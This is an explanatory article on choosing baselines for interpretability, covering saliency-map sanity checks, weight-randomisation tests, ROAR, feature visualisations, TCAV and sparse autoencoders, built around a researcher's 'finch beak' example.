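The researcher can look for differences that an edge detector couldn't produce. A finch photograph usually contains other sharp edges, such as twigs and wing bars, so she can group pixels by edge strength and compare the saliency of beak pixels with that of other pixels in the same group. If beak pixels are consistently more salient than equally sharp twig pixels, edge strength alone doesn't explain the difference, though the beak's position in the photograph still might.

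She can also recompute the map for another class, such as "fire engine". An edge map doesn't depend on the class, and if her saliency map doesn't change either, it can't explain why the network chose "finch". A map that does change passes this check, but the change may have nothing to do with the beak. Randomising the network's weights tests more directly whether the map depends on what the network learned.

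### Baselines that ignore the photograph too

Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle, so a map that is always brightest in the centre can get a good localisation score without using the network or the photograph.

A simple version is a round blob whose brightness falls off from the centre as a Gaussian. Suppose its standard deviation is a quarter of the image's width and height, and the target region is a central box with half the image's width and height. The box covers 25% of the area, so a uniform map scores 0.25. The box extends one standard deviation from the centre in each direction and the image extends two, so the blob scores (0.683 ÷ 0.954)² ≈ 0.51. A saliency method that scored 0.5 on such images would score twice as high as a uniform map but no higher than the blob.

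An average mask uses more information. The researcher outlines the target region in a set of training images, lines the images up and calculates how often each pixel falls inside the outline:

*M*(*p*) = (number of training images in which *p* is inside the region) ÷ (number of training images)

She then uses *M* as the map for every test image. The outlines must come from images other than the ones being scored, or the baseline would contain part of the answer.

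This baseline is especially useful for medical scans because the body is in roughly the same position each time. If a disease usually appears in the lower lungs, the average mask will be bright there for every patient. A saliency map that locates the disease less well than this mask is a worse guide to its position than past cases are. Finches' heads can be almost anywhere in the frame, so their average mask would probably be broad and easy to beat.

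Each of these baselines accounts for a different explanation of a high score:

| Baseline map | What it uses | What might explain a tie with the saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | Nothing | The map does not locate the region at all |
| Centred blob | The usual framing of photographs | The region tends to be in the middle |
| Average mask | The region's position in other images | The region tends to be in the same place |
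| Edge map | Contours in this image | The region has sharp edges |
| Difference from the reference input | Pixel values in this image | The region is unusually bright or dark |

The researcher should include the strongest baseline she can reasonably build, though she doesn't need to beat every baseline by the same amount. If she reported only that her maps beat random scores, she would leave out the edge detector's 0.27.

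### Testing the baselines by removing pixels

A localisation score requires someone to decide where a map should be bright. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) avoids this with a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", which checks whether the highlighted pixels contain information that a network needs.

In this test, a saliency method first ranks the pixels of every training and test image. The researchers then replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour. They train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means the removed pixels were more useful.

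Retraining takes a lot of compute but makes a large difference. Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs. A network that had never seen such images fell from 76.68% accuracy to 0.5%, while networks trained on the altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the images' unfamiliar look rather than from lost information.

They included a random ranking and a Sobel filter as baselines, and repeated the test on ImageNet, on food photographs and on the bird photographs in Birdsnap. Removing the pixels ranked highest by ordinary gradients, integrated gradients or Guided Backprop did less damage than removing pixels at random, on every dataset and at every level of removal. These three methods also did no better than the Sobel filter.

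Averaging the maps of noisy copies, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help. But SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad, which uses their variance, clearly beat both baselines. The best results came from applying them to ordinary gradients on ImageNet and the food photographs, and to Guided Backprop on Birdsnap. So a basic method that does poorly may still have a useful variant.

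Part of the problem seems to be the sign of the scores. Squaring the basic methods' scores, without averaging, put these methods slightly ahead of the random ranking. Squaring doesn't change the order of positive scores, so the gain presumably came from pixels with strongly negative scores, which moved from the bottom of the ranking towards the top.

ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network rather than the one that produced the maps, a limitation Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. If several pixels carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. The result is also a method's average performance on a dataset, so it can't show whether the finch map is correct.

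*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the retrained network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a method removes the outline of a bird, the grey pixels that replace it still show the bird's shape. This could make both the Sobel filter and edge-like saliency methods look worse than they are, and may partly explain why random removal did more damage.

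A later test found that smoothness also matters. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images. With integrated gradients and Guided Backprop, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were removed, which fits the earlier findings. Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method, InputIBA, but the two performed about equally when the InputIBA maps were smoothed. A smooth saliency map may therefore beat a sharp edge map partly because it is smooth, which is another reason to blur both maps equally.

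### The effect of the replacement value

Many researchers skip the retraining and use two scores that take less compute, deletion and insertion. Deletion replaces the most important pixels step by step and adds up the model's class scores along the way, so a lower total is better. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values and restores the most important pixels first, so a higher total is better. Both need a reference input to supply the replacement values.

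Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested how much this choice matters in *Back to the Baseline* ("baseline" in the title means the reference input). They compared more than 15 saliency methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using replacements that included black, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods under Deletion changed considerably with the replacement, so a researcher could make a favoured method look better by choosing a replacement that suits it.

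The same thing can happen in a model with two pixels. Suppose it computes 2*x₁* + *x₂*, and the pixels are 3 and 1, for a score of 7. If the replacement is zero, removing the first pixel first gives scores of 1 and 0, for a total of 1. Removing the second pixel first gives 6 and 0, for a total of 6, so the first order is better because its total is lower. Suppose instead that "removing" a pixel means adding random noise between 0 and 1, which averages 0.5. Starting with the first pixel then gives average scores of 8 and 8.5, while starting with the second gives 7.5 and 8.5, so the second order is better.

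Picard and colleagues analyse this for linear models in general. When pixels are replaced with zeros, the best order for removing them depends on each pixel's weight multiplied by its value, which favours methods such as integrated gradients. When noise is added instead, the best order depends only on the weights. They conclude that the ordinary gradient is then optimal, but they appear to have the direction reversed. Adding noise that is never negative to a pixel with a positive weight raises the score, so the best order for Deletion starts with the smallest weights. Their main point still holds, because the best order changes with the replacement.

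Insertion gave more stable rankings for a ResNet50, a convolutional network, but about 80% of the Insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data, as measured by the network's internal activations. The Insertion rankings were less stable for a vision transformer.

No standard replacement both removed information well and kept the images close to the training data. Picard and colleagues propose generating an image that produces almost no activity just before the model's final layer. This gave a better balance, but it requires a separate image for every model.

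If the researcher uses Deletion to compare her saliency maps with edge maps, she should repeat the test with several replacements for the deleted pixels, because black would barely change a dark beak while average grey might change it considerably. She should test the edge maps and a random ranking with the same replacements, and report any replacement for which her saliency maps do worse.

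## Comparing a saliency map with one from a randomised model

A randomised model is a closer comparison than an edge detector because it has the same architecture as the researcher's network and lacks only what that network learned.

### Three ways to remove what a network learned

Adebayo and colleagues removed the learned information in three ways. The first, cascading randomisation, works from the top of the network down:

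1. Compute the saliency map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers and compute the map again for the same class.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and repeat until no learned weights remain.
4. Measure how closely each new map resembles the first one.

Inception v3 groups its layers into blocks, so they randomised it one block at a time, in 17 stages. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and drawing them from a uniform distribution gave the same results.

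The second procedure randomises one layer at a time and keeps all the others trained. This shows how much the map depends on each layer separately.

The third procedure changes the training data. The researchers shuffle the labels among the training images, so a finch may be labelled "crow", and train a new network of the same architecture until it predicts the shuffled labels for more than 95% of these images. It can only do this by memorising the labels, and it does no better than guessing on new images. They then compare its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Unlike a network with random weights, this one has been trained, but on data with no real relationship between images and labels.

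### Which maps changed

When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a model's weights, Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change on any of the architectures or datasets they tested. Randomising one layer at a time gave similar results.

Integrated gradients gave mixed results. In the saliency map for a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape was still visible after the weights in several blocks were randomised, but the rank correlation between the map's signed scores and those from the trained model dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

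When the model was trained on shuffled labels, the gradient maps again changed substantially. The Guided Backprop maps also changed visibly, but for a handwritten zero they still had positive scores over most of the digit, so a viewer could easily mistake them for a sensible explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues trained the classifier Inception v4 to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones, and made a Guided Backprop saliency map for one X-ray. They then replaced all the network's weights with random ones and made the map again. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, even though the randomised network could not estimate age.

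Whether a method passes the randomisation test can depend on the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing, but by structural similarity (SSIM), its maps for the randomised Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as Guided Backprop's did.

The researcher with the finch replaces all of her network's weights with random ones and scores the new maps on the beak (the numbers are invented):

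| Map | Published photograph | Median of 500 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Edge detector | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Randomised model | 0.38 | 0.26 |

On the published photograph, the trained network scores 0.24 higher than the randomised one. The two models' medians differ by only 0.03, so the photograph makes training look far more important than it usually is. Even on this photograph, the randomised model puts 38% of its positive attribution on the beak, which covers 8% of the image.

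### The dispute over signs and black pixels

In an earlier paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues claimed that the maps of random and trained networks were similar both visually and quantitatively. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the creators of integrated gradients, argued in reply that the similarity came from how Adebayo and colleagues had processed the maps.

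With a black reference input, integrated gradients gives zero attribution to black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical image in MNIST, the dataset of handwritten digits used in this test. The maps of any two networks therefore share these zeros. After taking absolute values, the zeros also share the lowest rank in both maps. If a share *k* of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other scores are unrelated, the expected rank correlation is about

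ρ = 3*k* ÷ (3*k* + (1 − *k*)²)

This gives 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are, whatever the networks learned.

Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels and found that the correlation between the absolute values of the trained and randomised networks' maps fell sharply once the output layer was random. It levelled off at around 0.4 because integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the input's difference from the reference input, which is the same for both networks. When they multiplied digits by random numbers instead of gradients, the average correlation between two such products was 0.424. When they kept the signs, the correlation between the two networks' maps fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

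They also objected to how the maps were displayed. When they showed positive and negative scores separately, parts of the digit 8 switched sign as the weights became random. Integrated gradients scores add up to the difference in class score between the image and the reference input, and this total shrank towards zero. Scaling every map to the same brightness range hides that change.

The later paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accepts that the signs change but maintains that viewers could still mistake a random network's map for a real explanation. Sundararajan and Taly agree that the way maps are displayed needs more work and don't claim to have shown that the maps are trustworthy. Their evidence covers only integrated gradients on MNIST.

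If the researcher publishes absolute values, she should run the comparison on absolute values, because those are what her readers see. When she correlates two maps, she should leave out pixels that match the reference input.

### When both networks should highlight the same thing

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that similar saliency maps from a trained and a randomised model may result from the task rather than from a fault in the saliency method. For example, if an image contains only a digit on a black background, a trained network should use the digit, and a random network also responds to it because there is nothing else to respond to.

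They describe this as confounding. The task determines what the trained network learns, but it also determines which images the researchers test. To isolate the effect of the network on the map *S* of an image *x*, they compare networks *M*ₜ trained on different tasks *t* with a random network *M*′:

Λ(*x*) = Σₜ (*S*(*x*; *M*ₜ) − *S*(*x*; *M*′)) × Pr(*t* | *x*)

The last term is the probability of the task given the image. The original test covers only one ordinary task, for which the difference may be close to zero.

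Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of what a random network responds to. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect which digits were incomplete. On complete digits, the trained network's Guided Backprop maps clearly differed from those of a random network.

Another task used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon. One photograph came from a group of five classes that determined the label, and the other came from five classes that didn't affect it. After training, a network reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples shown, its gradient and Guided Backprop maps highlighted only the espresso. The maps of a random network highlighted both photographs, as did those of a network pretrained on ordinary photographs but not on the pairs.

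These examples refute the claim that Guided Backprop never depends on what a network has learned. But they don't show that the bone-age map reflects learning. Even a map that highlights the right region is not evidence of learning if a random network produces the same map.

The researcher could adapt this approach by adding a red or blue disc to a corner of every bird photograph. She would train one network to identify the species and another, with the same architecture, to identify the disc's colour. The second network can identify the colour without using the beak. If its maps are as bright at the beak as the first network's, that brightness doesn't come from learning to recognise birds.

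### Noise passes the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a contradiction between randomisation tests and a test that blurs parts of the image. For the blurring test, they took the 30 image regions that each method scored highest, replaced them one by one with blurred versions, and measured how much the class score fell. On three convolutional networks, Guided Backprop did substantially better than ordinary gradients and integrated gradients, which reversed the randomisation results.

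Noise is part of the explanation, because it lowers the similarity between maps. SSIM includes the covariance of the two maps, which is about zero if either map consists of independent random numbers. A method that ignored the network and drew new random numbers each time would pass the randomisation test almost perfectly. Gradients in deep networks with ReLU units behave somewhat like noise, so their low similarity after randomisation may come partly from the noise rather than from anything the network learned.

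The researcher can check for this by training a second network on the correct labels from a different random start. If the two trained networks' maps differ as much as those of a trained and a random network, the difference between trained and random is only weak evidence that training matters. The two trained networks' maps might differ because the networks rely on different features, so this check can't settle the question alone.

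The other part of the explanation is that the lower layers are still trained. If they don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't use it, so a faithful map has to leave the grass dark both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues found that when they randomised everything above layer 12 in the classifier VGG-16, grass, skin and the surface of a lake remained unimportant in the maps.

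Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for cases where a unit has two groups of inputs, one more active than the other, and every input gets a random weight with an average of zero. If the groups are equally large and the more active one, with five times the activity, pushes the unit upwards, the other has only about a 6% chance of pushing it up at least as far. The parts of a photograph that strongly activate the last trained layer will therefore probably stay bright in the map.

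Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of such a network, ResNet-34, the network's class scores remained strongly related to the original scores. A faithful saliency map should therefore change little too.

The argument about trained lower layers no longer applies once the cascade has randomised every layer. Guided Backprop maps still looked the same at that point because the method partially recovers the image, as Nie and colleagues described. The blurring test isn't decisive either. Its result depends on how it alters the image, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, and Guided Backprop did worse than random removal when Hooker and colleagues retrained the network.

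Binder and colleagues accept that changing a network's weights should change its explanation. They recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass, because the method with the lowest similarity between the original and randomised maps may just be the noisiest.

### Two repaired tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to correct these problems. Their first version of the test averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of each photograph before comparing networks, which removes much of the noise from the maps. It also randomises the network from the bottom up, so that trained lower layers can't preserve the old pattern.

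Averaging made gradient maps look much less sensitive to randomisation, while Guided Backprop maps barely changed. The largest SSIM gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore accounts for some of the difference between methods, but most of it remains after averaging.

Their second version doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into bins and computes the entropy, ξ = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of pixels in bin *i*. It then measures the relative increase after randomising the whole network:

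*q* = (ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) ÷ ξ(trained)

If 90% of the trained map's pixels fall into one bin and 10% into another, the entropy is 0.325. If randomising the model makes the split even, the entropy rises to 0.693, so *q*, the relative increase, is 1.13. The idea is that a random network's map should be more disordered than a trained network's.

Guided Backprop ranked above ordinary gradients by this measure, but a map of random numbers did not always rank last. The measure is also of little use for the beak caption because the bins ignore position. If the brightness moved from the beak to a branch without changing in strength, *q* would be zero.

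Hedström and colleagues also measured how consistent the tests were under small and large disturbances, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the new versions scored highest in each of 16 settings, though often by less than the margin of error. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the new ones between 0.53 and 0.74, so none is very reliable. All the saliency methods changed at least somewhat after randomisation, which is enough to pass on a pass-or-fail reading, so a pass is weak evidence.

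### Vision transformers and other recent tests

Researchers still use the test, often on vision transformers, which split an image into patches and repeatedly exchange information between them. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports that cascading randomisation of a small transformer's attention layers destroyed the maps produced by the paper's method.

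The choice of measure matters as much for vision transformers. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares a vision transformer's built-in explanation maps before and after full randomisation. Their cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of scores, was 0.963. But the rank correlation between their patch scores was negative, and their top tenths of patches overlapped by 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance.

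Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative scores. If the scores in both maps vary by about 20% around the same average, two unrelated maps have a cosine similarity of about 1 ÷ (1 + 0.2²), or 0.96. The similarity of 0.963 is therefore not evidence that the map survived randomisation.

Rank correlation can also stay high while SSIM falls. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16 and tested the SplitLRP method. The rank correlation stayed at about 1.00, while SSIM fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves SSIM out because of Binder and colleagues' criticism.

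Other choices can hide a change. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) defines the change as one minus the absolute correlation, so a map whose signs had all reversed would count as unchanged. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), randomising one layer alone left a correlation of 0.92, while randomising each of the other three layers tested left about 0.1. A researcher who tested only the layer that gave 0.92 would have wrongly concluded that randomisation barely changes the map.

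### What a pass and a failure prove

If a map looks the same after full randomisation, it can't support a claim about what the network learned. It may still highlight the correct region, for example when the image is a single digit on a black background. Failing the test with one task, display and measure also doesn't prove that the method would fail with others.

If a saliency map changes when the model's weights are randomised, the map depends on the weights in some way. A meaningless map can change too, so *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) goes too far when it infers from low similarity after randomisation that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes randomising the weights and shuffling the labels as necessary but not sufficient checks.

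Nor does a pass for the whole map establish a claim about the beak, which could stay equally bright while everything around it changes.

### From dead salmon to a statistical test

A lead of 0.03 could be due to chance, since another set of random weights would give a slightly different score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a test that accounts for this variation. Its examples come from language models, but the test works for any score.

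The paper begins with a version of the salmon experiment. It gives random weights to BERT, a language model that turns text into lists of numbers, and runs it on 300 sentences from film reviews. It then correlates the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the review was positive. Some correlations are significant at the 5% level, as expected from so many tests. The paper deliberately omits the usual correction for multiple tests, which it says should remove these results.

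Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations, pose a harder problem. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words tend to occur in positive reviews. It will then predict sentiment better than chance even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

The proposed test computes the same score *T* for the trained network and for *B* randomised ones:

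*p* = (1 + number of randomised networks with a score of at least *T*) ÷ (*B* + 1)

The smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20 randomised networks and 1/101, or about 0.0099, with 100. The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 randomised networks:

| What the probe predicts | Compared with guessing or a simple baseline | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
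| Sentiment of film reviews, from BERT | Every layer is clearly better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech, from BERT | Effects are larger | Only the middle layers are significantly better, and effects are much smaller |
| Locations of places, from the language model Pythia-160m | The input embeddings are far better (*Z* ≈ 100) | The final layers are better (*Z* ≈ 25) |

*Z* measures the size of the effect relative to the variation in the comparison results. The two values for locations come from different layers, so they don't show that the effect shrank to a quarter. The embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words before the layers process them, already explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers improved on that, which suggests they add some spatial information.

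For the location task, the paper kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. Other randomised models address other questions:

| What the researcher changes | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| All weights | Could the architecture and input produce the result without training? |
| Only some blocks | Was the information already there before those blocks? |
| The orientation of the activations, by a random rotation | Does the result depend on these particular neurons or directions? |
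| The training stage, by using an earlier checkpoint | Did the result appear only later in training? |
| The labels, by shuffling them | Does the result depend on the real link between inputs and labels? |

For saliency maps, the paper suggests a score that measures how well each pixel's attribution matches the effect of changing that pixel. That score would be a poor choice here because a perfectly faithful method would get the top score on random networks too, so the test would show no difference and *p* would be 1. The beak score fits the caption better because it measures where the map is bright.

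The researcher picked her published photograph for its clear map, so she should test the median over all 500 photographs instead. If 2 of 20 randomised networks reached her trained network's median of 0.29, *p* would be 3/21, or about 0.14, and she couldn't rule out chance. If none did, *p* would be 0.048. At a threshold of 5%, up to one in twenty networks that had learned nothing would pass, so the paper's claim that no dead-salmon results can remain when the test randomises all the weights is too strong.

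## Choosing baselines for neurons and learned features

The researcher also looks at single units inside her network. The nine photographs that most activate one unit all show a beak, so she calls it "the beak neuron". This is more persuasive than one heat map, but the photographs could look just as coherent if the unit had not learned to detect beaks, because photographs that strongly activate the same unit probably have something in common even in an untrained network. She therefore needs a separate baseline for these photographs, and the right one depends on her claim.

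### Photographs as a baseline for synthetic images

Many papers illustrate a unit with a feature visualisation, a synthetic image made to activate the unit as strongly as possible. The procedure starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the activation. The results tend to look noisy, so researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking images. Supporters argue that these images isolate what causes the response. This is harder with photographs because, for example, dogs' eyes usually appear with dogs' faces, and either could be what activates the unit.

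A simpler way to explain a unit is to show the photographs that activate it most. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) intended these photographs as a baseline and found that they worked better than the synthetic images. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature map of the classifier InceptionV1 and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly.

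In the first experiment, 10 people familiar with such networks judged 45 feature maps. They were correct 92% of the time with photographs as examples, 82% with synthetic images and close to 50% without examples. When they were correct, they also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. The gap in accuracy was wider in a second experiment with 23 people and 80 feature maps, at 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 73% with a photograph and 64% with a synthetic image.

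The test arguably favours photographs, because the images participants had to judge were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mainly want to explain how units behave on natural inputs. That is a fair answer for the beak neuron, but the result is weaker evidence about which pattern of pixels would be enough to excite a unit.

Nine of the 45 feature maps were hand-picked because they seemed easy to interpret. Participants were slightly more accurate on these than on the randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not significant with either kind of image. With only ten participants and nine hand-picked maps, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

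Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested the claim about causes more directly. They made two copies of a strongly activating photograph and covered part of each with a square patch, placed where it reduced the unit's activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants were asked to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly. Of five groups of 50 people, four each saw a different kind of example and the fifth saw none.

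Participants who saw synthetic images were correct about 68% of the time, compared with 66% to 67% for those who saw photographs or other alternatives and 60% for those who saw no examples. The synthetic images therefore added about 8 percentage points. The other 10 points above the 50% expected from guessing come from what people can work out from the covered photographs alone. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden was correct 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose patch hides the less varied area, such as plain sky.

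Photographs are also more helpful than synthetic images in models other than InceptionV1. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine vision models. They drew units at random, choosing a layer first and then a unit within it. Photographs did better wherever they compared the two, even in a network trained to resist adversarial changes to its input, for which the synthetic images were clearly better than for the ordinary version. None of the newer models had units that were easier to interpret than those of InceptionV1, which dates from almost a decade earlier.

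If the researcher publishes a synthetic picture of a beak, she should print the top-activating photographs next to it. If she tests whether people understand the unit, she also needs a group that sees no examples.

### Random image sets as a baseline for concepts

A network may represent a concept by a combination of units. Kim and colleagues' method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), looks for such combinations. For the concept "striped", it takes a set of striped images and a set of random ones, records the network's activations for each image in one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The concept vector *v* is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped images.

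The method then measures whether moving a photograph's activations *f*(*x*) slightly in that direction would raise the score *h* for a class such as "zebra":

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which *S*(*x*) is positive.

A set of random images also yields a vector with a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random images for comparison. They expect a meaningful concept to give consistent scores across these runs. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, and tighten the significance threshold because they test two hypotheses.

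However, a meaningless concept can also be consistent if the concept images stay the same in every run. Suppose the concept is a random batch of photographs, *v* is the difference between the two sets' average activations, and the layer is the last one, where the class score is a weighted sum of the activations. The gradient is then the same for every zebra, so each run gives a score of exactly 0 or 1. If the batch lies further in the zebra direction than 80% of random batches, the score will be 1 in about 80% of the runs. Over 500 runs, an average of 0.8 is very significantly different from 0.5. Only batches between roughly the 45th and 55th percentiles would fail the test, so about nine in ten meaningless concepts would pass.

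This is an extreme case, and earlier layers should usually give less extreme scores. But the 500 runs share their concept images, so they aren't independent evidence. A safer baseline is to treat many random batches as mock concepts and run the whole procedure on each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the researcher's beak photographs give an average score of 0.84 for "finch", and 6 of 100 mock concepts give an average at least as far from 0.5. Then *p* is (1 + 6)/101, or about 0.07, so she can't rule out chance at the 5% level.

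Random photographs are also easy to tell apart from close-ups of beaks, because they differ in many ways besides the beak. Kim and colleagues describe a variant that trains the classifier to separate two related concepts, such as brown and black hair. Using close-ups of birds' feet instead of random photographs would make it harder for the classifier to rely on feathers or sharp focus.

Kim and colleagues also sorted photographs of stripes by their similarity to a concept vector for "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes. These three look alike, but every photograph in the collection showed stripes. Sorting the same collection with vectors from random images would show how often three similar patterns rank highest without the "CEO" vector.

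### A randomised language model as a baseline for SAE features

Researchers can test SAE features with the same kinds of randomised models they use to test saliency maps and probes. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of the same models. One version had the weights from before training. Another had every weight matrix replaced with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. A third also had random weights but kept the trained embeddings.

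They also included a control that used trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token (a word or part of a word) a new random embedding, so the model received a different input each time the same word appeared.

They automatically scored 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. A language model read passages that activated a feature and wrote an explanation of it, then used that explanation in two tests. In the "fuzzing" test, it judged whether the tokens marked in new passages were the ones that activated the feature. In the "detection" test, it judged which passages contained activating tokens.

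For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Detection scores were similarly close. In many settings, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of random models about as well as those of trained ones. A researcher who used only the control as a baseline would have wrongly concluded that a high score showed learning.

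Example features suggest why the scores are so close. In the untrained version of the largest model, one feature's top passages all contain the word "trainers", whether it refers to tennis coaches, simulators or Asics shoes. In a fully randomised version, another feature responds to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The automatic explanation of this second feature describes people or entities with authority over something, which shows how easily a language model can infer a spurious theme from a set of examples.

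Random layers can preserve sparse structure in their inputs. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few feature directions, *x* = *Dz*, where most entries of *z* are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. This changes the directions, but the same few features are active, so an SAE may still find them. Heap and colleagues show in small simulations that random networks may also make their inputs look sparser, but they leave open which of these two effects explains their results.

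Token entropy did separate the trained models from the randomised ones. Heap and colleagues calculated the share of each feature's total activation that falls on each distinct token in its top-activating examples, then took the entropy of those shares. The entropy is 0 for a feature that responds only to "trainers" and log 4, or about 1.39, for one that responds equally to four different tokens. In the trained models, entropy increased in later layers, as it should if features there respond to more abstract properties. Features of the randomised models generally had lower entropy and did not become more complex in later layers.

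High entropy, meaning that a feature responds to many different tokens, doesn't show that the feature was learned, because the control also had high-entropy features, but with poor explanations. In the largest model, only the trained version had high-entropy features with good explanations, so it seems better to plot entropy and explanation score for each feature than to average the explanation scores. Low entropy doesn't show that a feature wasn't learned, since the trained model also had single-word features, such as one for "Security" in its first layer.

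The scores work better for some models. Randomised versions of the smaller models scored relatively low, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. They say that SAEs may capture information in trained models that random ones lack, but conclude that a high average score doesn't show that they do.

### A partly random SAE as a baseline

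The SAE can also be randomised while the language model stays intact. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this separately for its two halves. For an activation *x*, the encoder calculates how active each feature *j* is, and the decoder uses those values to reconstruct the activation:

*zⱼ* = *f*(*wⱼ*·*x* + *bⱼ*) and *x̂* = Σ *zⱼdⱼ* + *b*

The function *f* sets most of the values to zero. The encoder weights *wⱼ* largely determine which texts activate feature *j*, and *dⱼ* is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction.

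They trained three baselines:

- The frozen decoder keeps the directions *dⱼ* random, but its encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder keeps the weights *wⱼ* random, but its activation thresholds and decoder learn.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each *dⱼ* move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stays at or above 0.8. Its encoder also learns.

In the main comparison, the baselines score 0.87 for interpretability and fully trained SAEs score 0.90. This score measures how accurately a language model judges which of 100 passages activate a feature, given the feature's description. Sparse probing selects the feature most closely related to a concept such as sentiment and uses it to predict that concept. On this test, the baselines score 0.69 and trained SAEs score 0.72.

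In causal editing, the baselines score 0.73 and trained SAEs 0.72. This test might replace the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check that the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves everything else.

These close results come from more than one baseline. The table gives averages over three training runs for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, on layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

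| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE in probing but does much worse in editing, while the soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE in editing but not in probing. If even one baseline comes close on a metric, a high score on that metric doesn't require fully learned features. But the table doesn't show that any one baseline is as good as a trained SAE.

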